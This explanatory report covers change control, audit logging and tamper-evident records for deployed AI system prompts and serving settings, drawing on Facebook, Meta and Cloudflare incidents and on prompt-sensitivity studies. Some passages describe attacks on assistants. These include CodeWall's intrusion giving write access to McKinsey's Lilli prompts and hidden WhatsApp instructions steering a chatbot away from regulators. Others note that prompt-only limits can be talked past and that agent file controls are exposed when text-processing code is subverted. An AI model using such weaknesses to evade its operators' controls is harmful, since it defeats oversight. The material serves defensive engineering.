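# Change management and tamper-evident logging for deployed prompts and serving configuration

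## Settings outside the weights and how a request meets them

Change management consists of the rules and tools an organisation uses to decide who may alter a running system, check each change before it takes effect and record it afterwards. Software companies have long applied it to program code. Tamper-evident logging keeps those records in a form that makes any later tampering detectable. Both are now relevant to AI assistants, because an assistant's answers depend on many things that training does not determine.

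A large language model stores what it learned in training as weights, which are billions of numbers that stay the same until the developer trains the model again. The operator, the company that offers the model to users, surrounds the weights with settings that someone with the right login can edit in minutes. These settings are called the serving configuration. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's messages. Safety classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block or flag them. Sampling settings control how the software picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. Tool permissions list the actions a model may take and which of them need a person's approval. Feature flags turn a behaviour on or off for some or all traffic while the software is running.

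The same weights can be used for quite different assistants. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it do not reach developers who call the model through the API, the interface for other companies' programs. The apps use several versions of the prompt. Anthropic publishes one of them, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

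### One assistant's settings in one record

Suppose an online shop, Alder Street Appliances, runs a customer-service assistant on a model that it hosts on its own servers. The shop is invented, and so is its configuration record:

| Field | Value in version 41 | Where operators often keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | support-model-3 | Environment variable (a value the server passes to a program at start-up) |
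| System prompt | "You help customers of Alder Street Appliances. Be brief. Do not invent policy details." | Code repository or database |
| Classifier threshold | Block any message that scores 0.80 or more | Database or configuration file |
| Temperature | 0.5 | Application code |
| Allowed tools | Look up an order: always. Refund: up to £50 alone, above £50 with staff approval | Configuration file or database |
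| Flags | new_returns_text: on for 10% of conversations | Flag service |

OpenAI's *Enhanced Prompt Management* announced a similar product, a versioned object that combined messages, tool definitions and model settings. If an operator instead keeps the fields in the separate places listed in the right-hand column, each has its own history or none, and a version number like 41 covers only part of what determines an answer.

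### From question to answer

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software first selects the model that will answer. The model's name is usually set in code or in an environment variable, while a flag service or traffic router controls what share of customers gets a newer version. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* describes five levels of operator maturity and introduces this weighted routing only at the fourth. The model can also change partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, a developer can usually send the same request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the equivalent switch for consumer app users who have opted in.

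Next the software assembles the system prompt. For the kettle request, it uses the text in the record and, in one conversation in ten, adds the extra paragraph controlled by the returns flag, so two customers on version 41 may get different instructions. More elaborate systems assemble the prompt from many more parts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a request through OpenClaw-style agents, open-source programs that let a model act on a user's computer and accounts. These programs build a new system prompt for each incoming event from the agent's identity files, relevant memories, tool descriptions, skill descriptions and the state of the session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how Anthropic's Claude Code joins 12 to 15 named sections, some of them recomputed at every turn.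 OpenAI's Codex gets its base prompts from a catalogue on a server and falls back on a bundled copy, so its instructions can change while the installed program stays the same.

A review that covers only the file labelled "system prompt" can miss instructions stored elsewhere. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes 102 blocks of text that never appeared on screen, found on 80 of the 545 pages Saltman read in WhatsApp's help centre. Most were harmless, but one forbade the AI to recommend contacting a data protection authority when a locked-out user wanted an account deleted. WhatsApp said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had exposed them.

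OpenAI and AWS give opposite advice on where prompt text should live. OpenAI's *Prompting* tells developers to treat prompts as application code and review them in the same pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reads before they take effect) as the rest of the product. OpenAI plans to shut down its stored prompt objects on November 30, 2026, and its migration guide asks customers to move the text into their own repositories. AWS lists embedding prompts in code as a common problem because every wording change then requires a full deployment. It recommends a separate versioned store, such as the one it sells. Either arrangement can include a change history and a review step, which matter more than where the text is stored.

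A prompt stored in an ordinary production database may be open to rewriting without a code change or a deployment. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is a security start-up's account of breaking into Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, in early 2026. It says the system prompts were in the same database as the chat messages, and the attack gave CodeWall write access to that database. A single database command could therefore have rewritten the assistant's instructions, though CodeWall does not report having done so. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so its account calls for some caution. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by an outside observer, judges the weakness credible but the claimed scope not fully evidenced. CodeWall lists 95 configurations across 12 model types, whereas Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes them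 as 95 writable system prompts.

With the prompt in place, the input classifier scores the customer's message. If her message scores 0.02, it passes because it is far below the threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would let nearly everything pass without changing the prompt. An operator that rents its model also depends on classifiers that the vendor runs. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that this model has a biology classifier in addition to the cybersecurity one. Some safeguards depend on the customer's account. OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents a request field for cybersecurity access programs. If the developer omits it, the API determines the program from the model and the organisation's permissions.

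Then the model generates its reply. It gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and repeats. Temperature, written T, enters at the conversion. If token i has score z_i, its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i/T), or in full:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

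Say the reply so far runs "We can offer you a", and only three continuations are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 0.5 the division turns the scores into 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the first token gets 54.6/63.0, or 0.87. The same arithmetic at three temperatures gives:

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
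| refund | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| replacement | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| voucher | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes "voucher" almost twelve times as likely, and the effect compounds over a reply. Across ten choices with these same scores, the software would pick the top token every time in about 24% of replies at T = 0.5 and about 0.1% at T = 2.

Several recent commercial models no longer let developers choose the temperature. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* requires a temperature of 1.0 or none, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it. *GPT-5 models*, a forum thread for OpenAI developers, quotes an error message returned when the temperature was set to 0.2. Alder Street can use 0.5 because it hosts its own model.

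Anthropic's customers can still set effort, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. A request that did not specify effort ran at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and, as Anthropic notes, runs at "medium" on Opus 5.5. A developer who leaves effort unspecified and then moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 goes back to "high", and Anthropic warns that this shows up only as different cost, delay and results. The operator's version history would record the new model name but not the change in effort, unless the operator writes every value down.

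To return the £38, the model writes a structured request for the refund tool. The runtime, which is ordinary software around the model, checks the request against the tool permissions, finds that the sum is under the £50 limit, and makes the payment. It is important that the runtime enforces this limit. Under OpenAI's specification, models give system prompts precedence over users' messages, but Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in prompt files works only through the model, so later text in the conversation can override it. If the shop had written its limit only in the prompt, a customer might have persuaded the assistant to exceed it.

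Coding agents stack several such checks. *Harness Engineering* describes how Claude Code checks an action against fixed pattern rules, then has a model rate its risk, then asks the user. Codex adds a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The strength of a permission list also depends on whether the code that enforces it is isolated from the rest of the agent. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverts the text-processing code is well placed to get around the file controls.

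An output classifier now scores the reply. If the shop shows text as the model produces it, the classifier has to run while the reply is being generated. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers classifiers that end a reply midway, when the user may already have read the beginning.

Finally, the software writes a request log, which for the kettle should contain the configuration version, the state of the returns flag, the model that answered, the classifier scores and the refund. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, records which model served each generation, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Without a record of the model, nobody could later tell a changed prompt from a changed route. AWS describes teams that collect complaints and quality scores but never link them to a configuration version, so they cannot tell which edit caused a decline.

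### The vocabulary of control

Version control stores every version of a file, along with its author, its time and what changed from the previous version. If the record is under version control, the shop can see that version 41 raised the refund limit and can restore version 40. Version control does not show whether the change was wise or whether the servers are running version 41.

An approval gate is a technical check that stops a change from going live until it meets set conditions, such as a second person's approval or a passed test. A written policy that asks for approval is not a gate, because a hurried engineer can ignore it. Many operators also allow an emergency path for skipping the gate in urgent cases, with a review afterwards.

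An audit log records who changed what, when, and with whose approval. It differs from the request log, which records what the assistant did for each user. An audit log should be append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones cannot be edited or deleted.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Changing one comma in the system prompt changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same hash. An auditor who recorded the hash of version 41 in March can therefore check in October whether a file is identical to that version, even if she never kept a copy.

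A tamper-evident log allows a check to reveal whether someone has altered past entries, usually by tying each entry to earlier ones with chains or trees of hashes. This is a weaker guarantee than a tamper-proof log, which nobody could alter, but tamper-proofing is hard to promise when the log's owner also owns the machines. Copies held by other people can also reveal changes. When WhatsApp removed its hidden notes in October 2026, Saltman had already saved every page, and the Internet Archive held versions from before and after. A check detects only some kinds of change. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a conversation if a developer alters the system prompt midway and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning, as Anthropic explains, but a new conversation under an altered prompt passes that check.

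### Who makes the edits

The most ordinary bad change is a mistake by an authorised engineer. Suppose she means to raise the shop's refund limit from £50 to £60 but types 600. Access controls won't stop her, because she is allowed to make the change. A colleague who reviews it, or a test that tries a £300 refund, might catch the error. The audit log would only help afterwards, by making the cause quicker to find.

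An insider can use a legitimate login to make unauthorized changes, as in the 2025 edits to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. Requiring a second approval blocks such changes, provided the insider cannot bypass it by writing directly to the live database.

An outsider with stolen access may look like an employee in the audit log, or may not appear there at all. CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail is true only where the operator has not set up logging for writes to the database that holds the prompt. A gate on the code repository does not protect a prompt stored elsewhere.

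AI agents, as well as people, now edit serving configuration. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that extend themselves by installing third-party skills or modifying their own code. Less extreme cases are already routine. Anthropic offers a command that has Claude Code migrate a project to a new model, and OpenAI offers a similar one that moves a project's prompts into code. Both commands change serving configuration. If the agent works under an engineer's login, the audit log will record the changes under the engineer's name, even though the engineer may not have read every line that changed.

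## Why settings have been easier to change than code

Long before large web companies had system prompts, they had settings that engineers could edit in minutes. The fullest account of how one company handled them is *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015), in which Facebook employees describe the system their company built. The system held switches for unfinished features, experiment parameters, rules for steering traffic between regions, and updates to machine-learning models.

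### Thousands of changes a day at Facebook

At Facebook, thousands of engineers changed configuration thousands of times a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a commentary on the paper of the same name, stresses that every engineer could change live settings, even though a small mistake could take down the whole site. According to *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of the paper by Continuous Delivery 2.0, 39% of submissions were automated, and peak volume grew 180% in ten months.

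A change went through up to four checks. First, programs called validators tested whether the new values obeyed developers' rules. Colleagues then reviewed the change as they would review code. If it affected the pages users see, automated tests ran it in a sandbox. The last check was a canary test, which applies a change to a small part of the live system and compares that part with the rest. In the paper's example, the change went to 20 servers, then to a cluster of thousands, and failed if users clicked noticeably less than on servers with the old settings. The canary test took about ten minutes, and the change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents in about 15 seconds.

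Facebook at first reviewed only some configuration changes and later made review mandatory, according to *Facebook Configuration Management* by Continuous Delivery 2.0. Even so, 16% of the high-impact incidents in a three-month period were related to configuration. That figure doesn't mean a settings change was riskier than a code change, because there were far more settings changes, and in some of the incidents the new setting only exposed a bug that was already in the code. In one case, the canary test rejected a change, but the engineer was able to deploy it anyway, which caused crashes.

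Newer figures from Meta, Facebook's parent company, show that checks rarely find anything. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that controls settings in Meta's phone apps. Developers committed configuration changes about 15 times as often as code changes and altered more than 2,700 values on an average workday. In one month the system ran 81,014 canary tests and caught 15 bugs, or one in about 5,400 tests. The small first stage missed all 15, and the second stage, which lasts four hours and covers half of the users, caught them. One bug, a bad value in an experiment on a small group of Android users, caused about 3,000 crashes before the test caught it.

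With odds like these, an engineer can make changes for years without seeing a test prove useful. Unsurprisingly, some engineers want to push minor changes without a full test, as Facebook's Maurer describes in *Fail at Scale*.

### Prompt edits in public repositories

No AI developer has published figures on its own system prompts comparable to Facebook's figures. The nearest evidence comes from GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code and its history. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) started with an existing collection of 61,448 prompts from 20,598 Python projects. They kept only English prompts of at least 15 words, from projects with at least 50 stars (a rough measure of popularity), ten contributors and six months of activity, which left 1,568 projects. They tracked the files containing these prompts up to August 2024 and found 1,262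 changed prompts in 243 projects, an average of about five per project.

The other 1,325 repositories showed no changes. This is probably partly due to the method, since developers often build prompts from short fragments and the 15-word minimum excludes many of those. Still, while some projects rewrite their prompts constantly, many seem to write a prompt once and leave it.

Of 942 changes to identifiable parts of a prompt, 60% affected the instructions and constraints on how the model should do its task, and only two changes affected the core task. Developers added material more than three times as often as they removed it, so the prompts tended to grow.

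Commit messages, the short notes developers attach to each saved change, rarely explained these edits. Of the 931 commits that changed prompts, 204 (21.9%) had messages that mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". The other 62, or one commit in 15, described the change or gave a reason for it. The history still holds the old and new wording, so an investigator could find out exactly what changed and when, but would often have to guess why. A developer who changes a prompt while building a feature may describe only the feature. The study classified about 60% of the commits as feature work, though this figure is rough because a language model sorted the commits with a method that was 51% accurate in earlier work.

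Some edits left a prompt contradicting itself. In one, a developer told the model to write code in chunks of 150 lines but left a later instruction to write the next 400. In another, the developer requested chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and then added "Keep it short!". In a third, the developer changed an instruction from buying movies to watching them but kept the tag that marks a purchase, which could matter a good deal if other software acts on the tag. To find such cases, Tafreshipour and colleagues had a language model screen all the changes. It flagged 205, and two of the researchers confirmed 15. About 1% of edits introduced a confirmed contradiction, and the true share could be higher, because nobody checked the changes the model didn't flag. An operator using the same screen as a gate would have had almost 13 false alarms for each confirmed contradiction.

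The researchers also examined whether prompt edits did what developers intended. They could run before-and-after comparisons in only seven of the 101 projects with documented prompt changes, because the rest lacked suitable tests or example inputs. In four of the seven, the model's answers changed as intended, in two they stayed the same, and in one they changed in a way the developer had not asked for. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The lack of usable tests in the other 94 is more telling, since these were established projects with several contributors.

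Later studies cover more prompts but give less detail about how people edit them. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examines 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories and finds that the usual tools suit prompts poorly. Git, the version control system behind GitHub, compares files line by line, so if a prompt paragraph is one long line, Git marks the whole line as changed whether someone fixed a comma or reversed a rule. Prompts also lack quality checks like those for code. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gathers 57,500 unique prompts from public code, which at least shows that storing prompts there is common. Files with standing instructions for coding assistants were still unusual in 2025. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, whose study is summarised in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), found AI configuration files in only 5% of the repositories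 they sampled.

All of these studies searched repositories, so they miss prompts that aren't under version control, such as text that an operator edits in a database or on a vendor's website. Those edits are probably the least controlled. The studies also can't show what happens inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, whose prompts reach far more people than a typical open-source project. Large developers may be more careful because they have release teams and more to lose, but they may be less careful in some respects because outsiders can't read their changes and complain. Apart from what the companies choose to publish, the evidence comes mostly from incidents, which are a skewed sample.

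### How settings bypass the checks on code

Much of the difference comes from how a change reaches users. New code has to be built into a program and released, and over the years companies have attached their tests and approvals to those two steps. A new setting needs neither step because the running program simply reads it. At Alder Street Appliances, the invented shop, a change to the refund code would set off automatic tests, while a change to the system prompt might only require someone to save a row in a database. This can happen without anyone deciding that prompts deserve fewer checks. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* notes that code usually goes through review and tests, while a single configuration option can change a system greatly and often sits in an environment that nobody tests.

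Mistakes in settings are also harder for software to detect. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects code with a misspelled variable. If an editor deletes the word "not" from "Do not invent policy details", the result is still good English and programs will accept it. Numeric settings have a milder form of this problem. In 2016 a Meta developer mistakenly changed the maximum number of comments that an app would fetch from 25 to 0. Zero is a valid number, and users saw no comments. A validator could have caught the error if someone had set a minimum of one comment, but such a rule is much harder to write for a paragraph of instructions. Testing for an exact reply doesn't work well either, because a model can word the same correct answer in many ways. The operator has to score a set of replies and decide how much variation to accept.

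The people who know what a prompt should say often aren't programmers. Alder Street's returns manager knows the refund policy better than the engineers do. If the prompt is in the code repository, she has to ask an engineer to make each change and then wait for the next release. AWS objects to keeping prompts in code because of this delay. The shop can remove the delay by giving her a web page where she edits the text herself, but then an engineer no longer reads her changes unless someone builds a review step into the page.

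Flag services were built for making changes quickly. In Meta's mobile system, experiments account for 41% of the parameters and gradual feature launches for another 26%. A team comparing two button colours on 1% of users doesn't need a week of approvals, because a bad choice would probably do little harm. Light approval becomes a problem when a team uses the same service for a classifier threshold or a block of instructions. Similarly, a prompt kept in a shared database gets the same access rules as the data around it, as in CodeWall's account of McKinsey's assistant.

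Split ownership makes it harder to see who should check a change. Meta asked the owners of each service to list the settings it depended on, so that the right canary tests would run. According to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, the lists were laborious to compile and went out of date, partly because services rely on shared libraries that read settings of their own. Meta eventually used software to track which servers read which settings. An AI assistant can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one team writes the system prompt, another sets the classifier threshold and a third runs the flags, each may approve a sensible change without knowing about the other two teams' changes.

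Finally, checks get in the way of good changes. Suppose a change sets off n canary tests, and test i passes a harmless change with probability p_i. If the tests fail independently, the chance that a harmless change gets through all of them is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

In a made-up example from @Scale, a harmless change passes all three of its tests 86% of the time. Adding three more tests, one of which passes only about 30% of harmless changes, cuts that to 23%. Without that unreliable test, the figure is 76%. Meta worried that too many false alarms would lead developers to avoid the tests, so it began to measure each test's reliability and skip the worst. It later saw one large problem that a skipped test might have caught. Even so, the automatic tests, which were optional at first, came to cover more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large problem.

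### Two worldwide pushes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. In late 2025 it had two large outages within three weeks, both set off by configuration that went to the whole network at once.

The first involved a machine-learning model that scores each request for signs of a bot. The model reads a list of traits, or features, from a configuration file that software rebuilds every few minutes. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions that morning. The change made more tables visible to the query that builds the file, so it started returning duplicate rows. The model used about 60 features and the network's software had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites got error pages. Because only part of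 the database had the new permissions at first, good and bad files alternated, and the team suspected an attack. Traffic largely recovered about three hours after the first errors, when engineers sent out an earlier version of the file.

A second person's approval would probably have done little here, since nobody had edited the file by hand. To catch the problem, someone reviewing the permissions change would have had to know that another team's query didn't specify which database to use. A gradual rollout would have helped much more, because only the first few servers would have crashed while the rest kept the old file. Having the old version also helped, but it only shortened the outage.

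The failure produced no error pages for customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, but every request received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real visitors. A bad system prompt is more likely to fail this way. The assistant keeps answering promptly and the servers look healthy, so a rollout that checks only for crashes would let the change through.

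On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually rolling out a higher size limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the code for years, though turning off an internal tool must have looked like the safer of the two changes. The resulting outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

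In *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, Cloudflare admits to "a serious gap" between how it handled configuration and software. New software went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, and the system reversed it automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes had none of these steps. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool, Snapstone, that gives them the same gradual release, and it said the completed work would have avoided both outages (Cloudflare, 2026). The transition itself caused another outage in February 2026, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to a change meant to replace a risky manual procedure with an automated one.

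### Fast edits as fast repairs

The best argument for making settings easy to edit is that something will eventually go wrong, and an edit will then be the fastest repair. Google considers simple, safe adjustment essential during an incident. OpenAI relied on it in April 2025, when it edited a system prompt as a first remedy for an update that made its model flatter users. A slow approval process would have delayed that remedy.

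When the app stopped showing comments, the developer quickly corrected the value on the server, but phones picked it up only when users restarted the app, and most took more than a day. Guo and colleagues describe the emergency push that Meta built in response, which in its strongest form makes the app restart at once with the corrected setting. Meta uses the emergency push about once a quarter to fix configuration errors, which suggests that an operator can keep a fast route for emergencies without sending every edit through it.

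Strict controls can also hinder people making repairs. During both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed. The company later set up backup access for 18 important services and had more than 200 employees practise using it in April 2026. Its engineers still value speed because bot operators change tactics quickly, but Cloudflare concedes that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary".

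These cases support restoring old settings quickly more than they support introducing new ones quickly. Cloudflare ended both outages by going back to an earlier state. A version that worked yesterday is fairly safe to restore, although the model or the code around it may have changed since. New text written in a hurry has no record of working. Using an off switch can also be risky. The one involved in the December outage had worked several times before, but Cloudflare had never used it on that type of rule.

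### Controls that prompt tools added later

Prompt-management tools let people who don't work in code use some of the practices of software release. The basic feature is a version history, as in OpenAI's stored prompt objects. Many tools also let operators label versions. The operator's software fetches whichever version is labeled "production", so moving the label from version 41 to version 42 puts the new prompt live. Moving it back reverses the change in seconds, without anyone having to write new text.

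If everyone with an account can move the label, however, the history records a bad release but does not prevent it. Langfuse, an open-source tool of this kind, already had versions and labels when it added protected labels, which only a project's administrators and owners can move. With such a tool, Alder Street's returns manager could write and try out version 42, but an administrator would have to put it live. An administrator could still write and release a prompt alone, because a protected label restricts who may publish but does not by itself require a second person.

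## Experiments on how much one setting changes a model's behaviour

How much checking a new prompt version needs depends partly on how much one edit can change the assistant's answers. Researchers measure this by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing one setting and giving the model the same tasks before and after. Because the software samples tokens at random, two runs can differ even with identical settings, so a sound comparison needs many tasks or many repeats.

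### Wording and placement of prompts

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites earlier work by Sclar and colleagues showing that small changes in a prompt can matter and, as a precaution, tests its five models on nearly every task in three wordings. In recent tests, the effect of rewording ranges from almost nothing to a complete reversal.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) put AI agents in simulated public services, such as healthcare and education, with prompts that left them free to choose what to do or gave them no goal. The researchers reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning, then ran a Llama model and a Qwen model ten times in each combination of wording and scenario. In the education scenario, 60% of Qwen's runs under the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction. That share fell to zero under one rewording and rose to 100% under the other. Ten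 runs give only a rough percentage, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The models' broad tendencies changed less with wording. Llama produced work in 30% to 100% of runs, while Qwen did so in 30% or fewer in 15 of 16 combinations.

In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked and ranked 20 genes from one table of experimental results. Given two prompts with similar meanings, some models chose nearly the same genes both times and others chose almost entirely different ones. Yet each prompt could give very stable lists when the researchers repeated it. If an engineer runs version 42 of a prompt twenty times and gets the same answer, she knows the answer is repeatable, but she also has to run version 41 to find out whether the new version changed it.

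Changing a prompt can break a model's output format. *Augur* (2026) describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, in which a model must choose one of five actions. In a test of only 11 cases, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B got eight right (73%) with the tool's own prompt. With a generic prompt it got none right, because it proposed actions that weren't on the list. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say had tied the model's output format to the prompt used in deployment. This is a reason for extra care when rewriting a fine-tuned model's prompt.

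Other edits have very little effect. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) changed "about" to "involving" in a prompt and collected 50 responses per wording from each of 13 models. Most measures of response variety changed little, although variety across all the models together rose modestly. The test covered only one topic.

None of these comparisons tested the same instruction in different positions. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), a study that recorded a hash of every prompt, lists order, length and position among the features that may affect a model. Position probably matters, since models give system prompts precedence over users' messages, but its effect is hard to quantify.

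### Reasoning effort

Changing the effort setting is often a one-word edit. *CaveBench* (2026) compared low and high effort on 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus, using the same prompts and images. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% for Sol, an OpenAI model, but lowered it from 15.5% to 8.0% for Google's Gemini. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a task about stress in a loaded material. There were only ten questions of each kind, so that fall from seven right answers to five could easily be chance.

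*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, across eight models and four benchmarks, raising the effort level often increased the overall success rate but also made models fail some tasks they had solved with less effort. An operator who looks only at the average would miss those failures. When software could reliably check the answer, starting at the lowest effort level and raising it only after a failure did at least as well as always using the highest.

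Setting a model's reasoning effort too low can prevent it from answering. When *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates, 88.8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses were invalid at low effort and none were at high effort. The low setting allowed 2,000 tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning before it wrote an answer. A monitor that scored only finished answers on one of the paper's measures of estimate quality would have reported an improvement for DeepSeek and Gemini at low effort, because they answered fewer questions and those tended to be the easier ones.

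*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to choose between fixed options and found that the effort setting made no detectable difference. The model never reasoned before choosing at low or medium effort, and did so in only 24 of 720 runs at high effort, so raising the setting rarely led it to reason. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, switched reasoning on in five models, and their choices stayed the same on 90% to 97% of items.

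### Sampling settings

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tasks were 50 school mathematics problems and 50 harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six models' scores on the multiple-choice questions fell by 17 to 38 percentage points, and the other seven models' scores fell by at most 10.

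The fragile models mostly failed by rambling until they reached the length limit or never stating an answer, rather than by giving more wrong answers. Post-training made a difference. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which another developer built from the same base model, lost 19. Of the two models from 2026, Qwen3.5-9B was fragile and Gemma-4-E4B was not, so the problem has not disappeared with newer models.

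Most operators set temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, and recent models seem fairly steady in that range. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on 1,094 factual questions at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points. GYROval compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings in 11 models and found no significant effect on value choices. In engineering tasks, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that temperature had almost no effect on two Gemma 4 models. The other models it tested got worse as temperature rose if they weren't reasoning.

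An operator that hosts its own model could easily guard against the worst of these losses by adding a validator that rejects temperatures above 1.0. Unusual generation settings can also make safety training less effective.

### The same weights at different providers

Companies that host the same open-weight model choose their own serving configurations, and the results can differ considerably. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, found that the model performed inconsistently across vendors and published a test for this inconsistency. It later extended the test in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

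vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran that test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Across about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and vLLM produced 218. The main cause was one missing parameter, which adds a marker telling the model that its turn has begun. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only parameters that the model's files explicitly declared, so it silently dropped this one, and the model carried on the conversation as plain text. Another fault inserted stray characters into some prompts. A third made vLLM throw away calls whose identifiers had an unexpected form.

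After the repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid tool calls and more than 300 invalid ones, some of them to tools that were not in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate.

According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning. The company's newer set of vendor checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is too long to run before every small edit.

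OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has had similar problems since its release in August 2025. That month, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to an early comparison. A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared hosted versions of the model with its own deployment of the official weights. Some hosted versions scored 22% on tool calling, while its own deployment scored 37%.

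Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes a test of 500 tool-calling tasks with three repeats each, plus 250 hard questions and 25 long-document questions with ten repeats each. The test standardises the sampling settings, so differences between providers come mainly from other choices, such as compressed weights, length limits and the code that reads tool calls. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 providers with combined scores between 78% and 104% of the reference. Scores slightly above 100% may be due to chance.

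These gaps are avoidable but still occur with newer models. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference in August 2026. For GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest limits on output length scored half the reference score or less on the hard questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.

Comparisons of whole services rarely isolate one setting. Durner, a blogger, ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b in two setups and got results that sometimes differed by ten points or more, but the setups differed in both hardware and serving software. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) include the time of measurement in their definition of a hosted model, since a provider can change how it serves a model without changing its name. They measured speed, price and compatibility, but not accuracy.

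### A disputed election test

A model can also behave differently in its developer's app and through the API. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when the US broadcaster NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots before the midterm elections (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story (2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

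Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Anthropic's apps add a system prompt that API requests don't receive, so the two setups did differ, but the difference may have had little effect on answers about facts such as registration deadlines. Readers would need the error rates and sample sizes from the nonprofit's comparison to judge how strong its evidence is.

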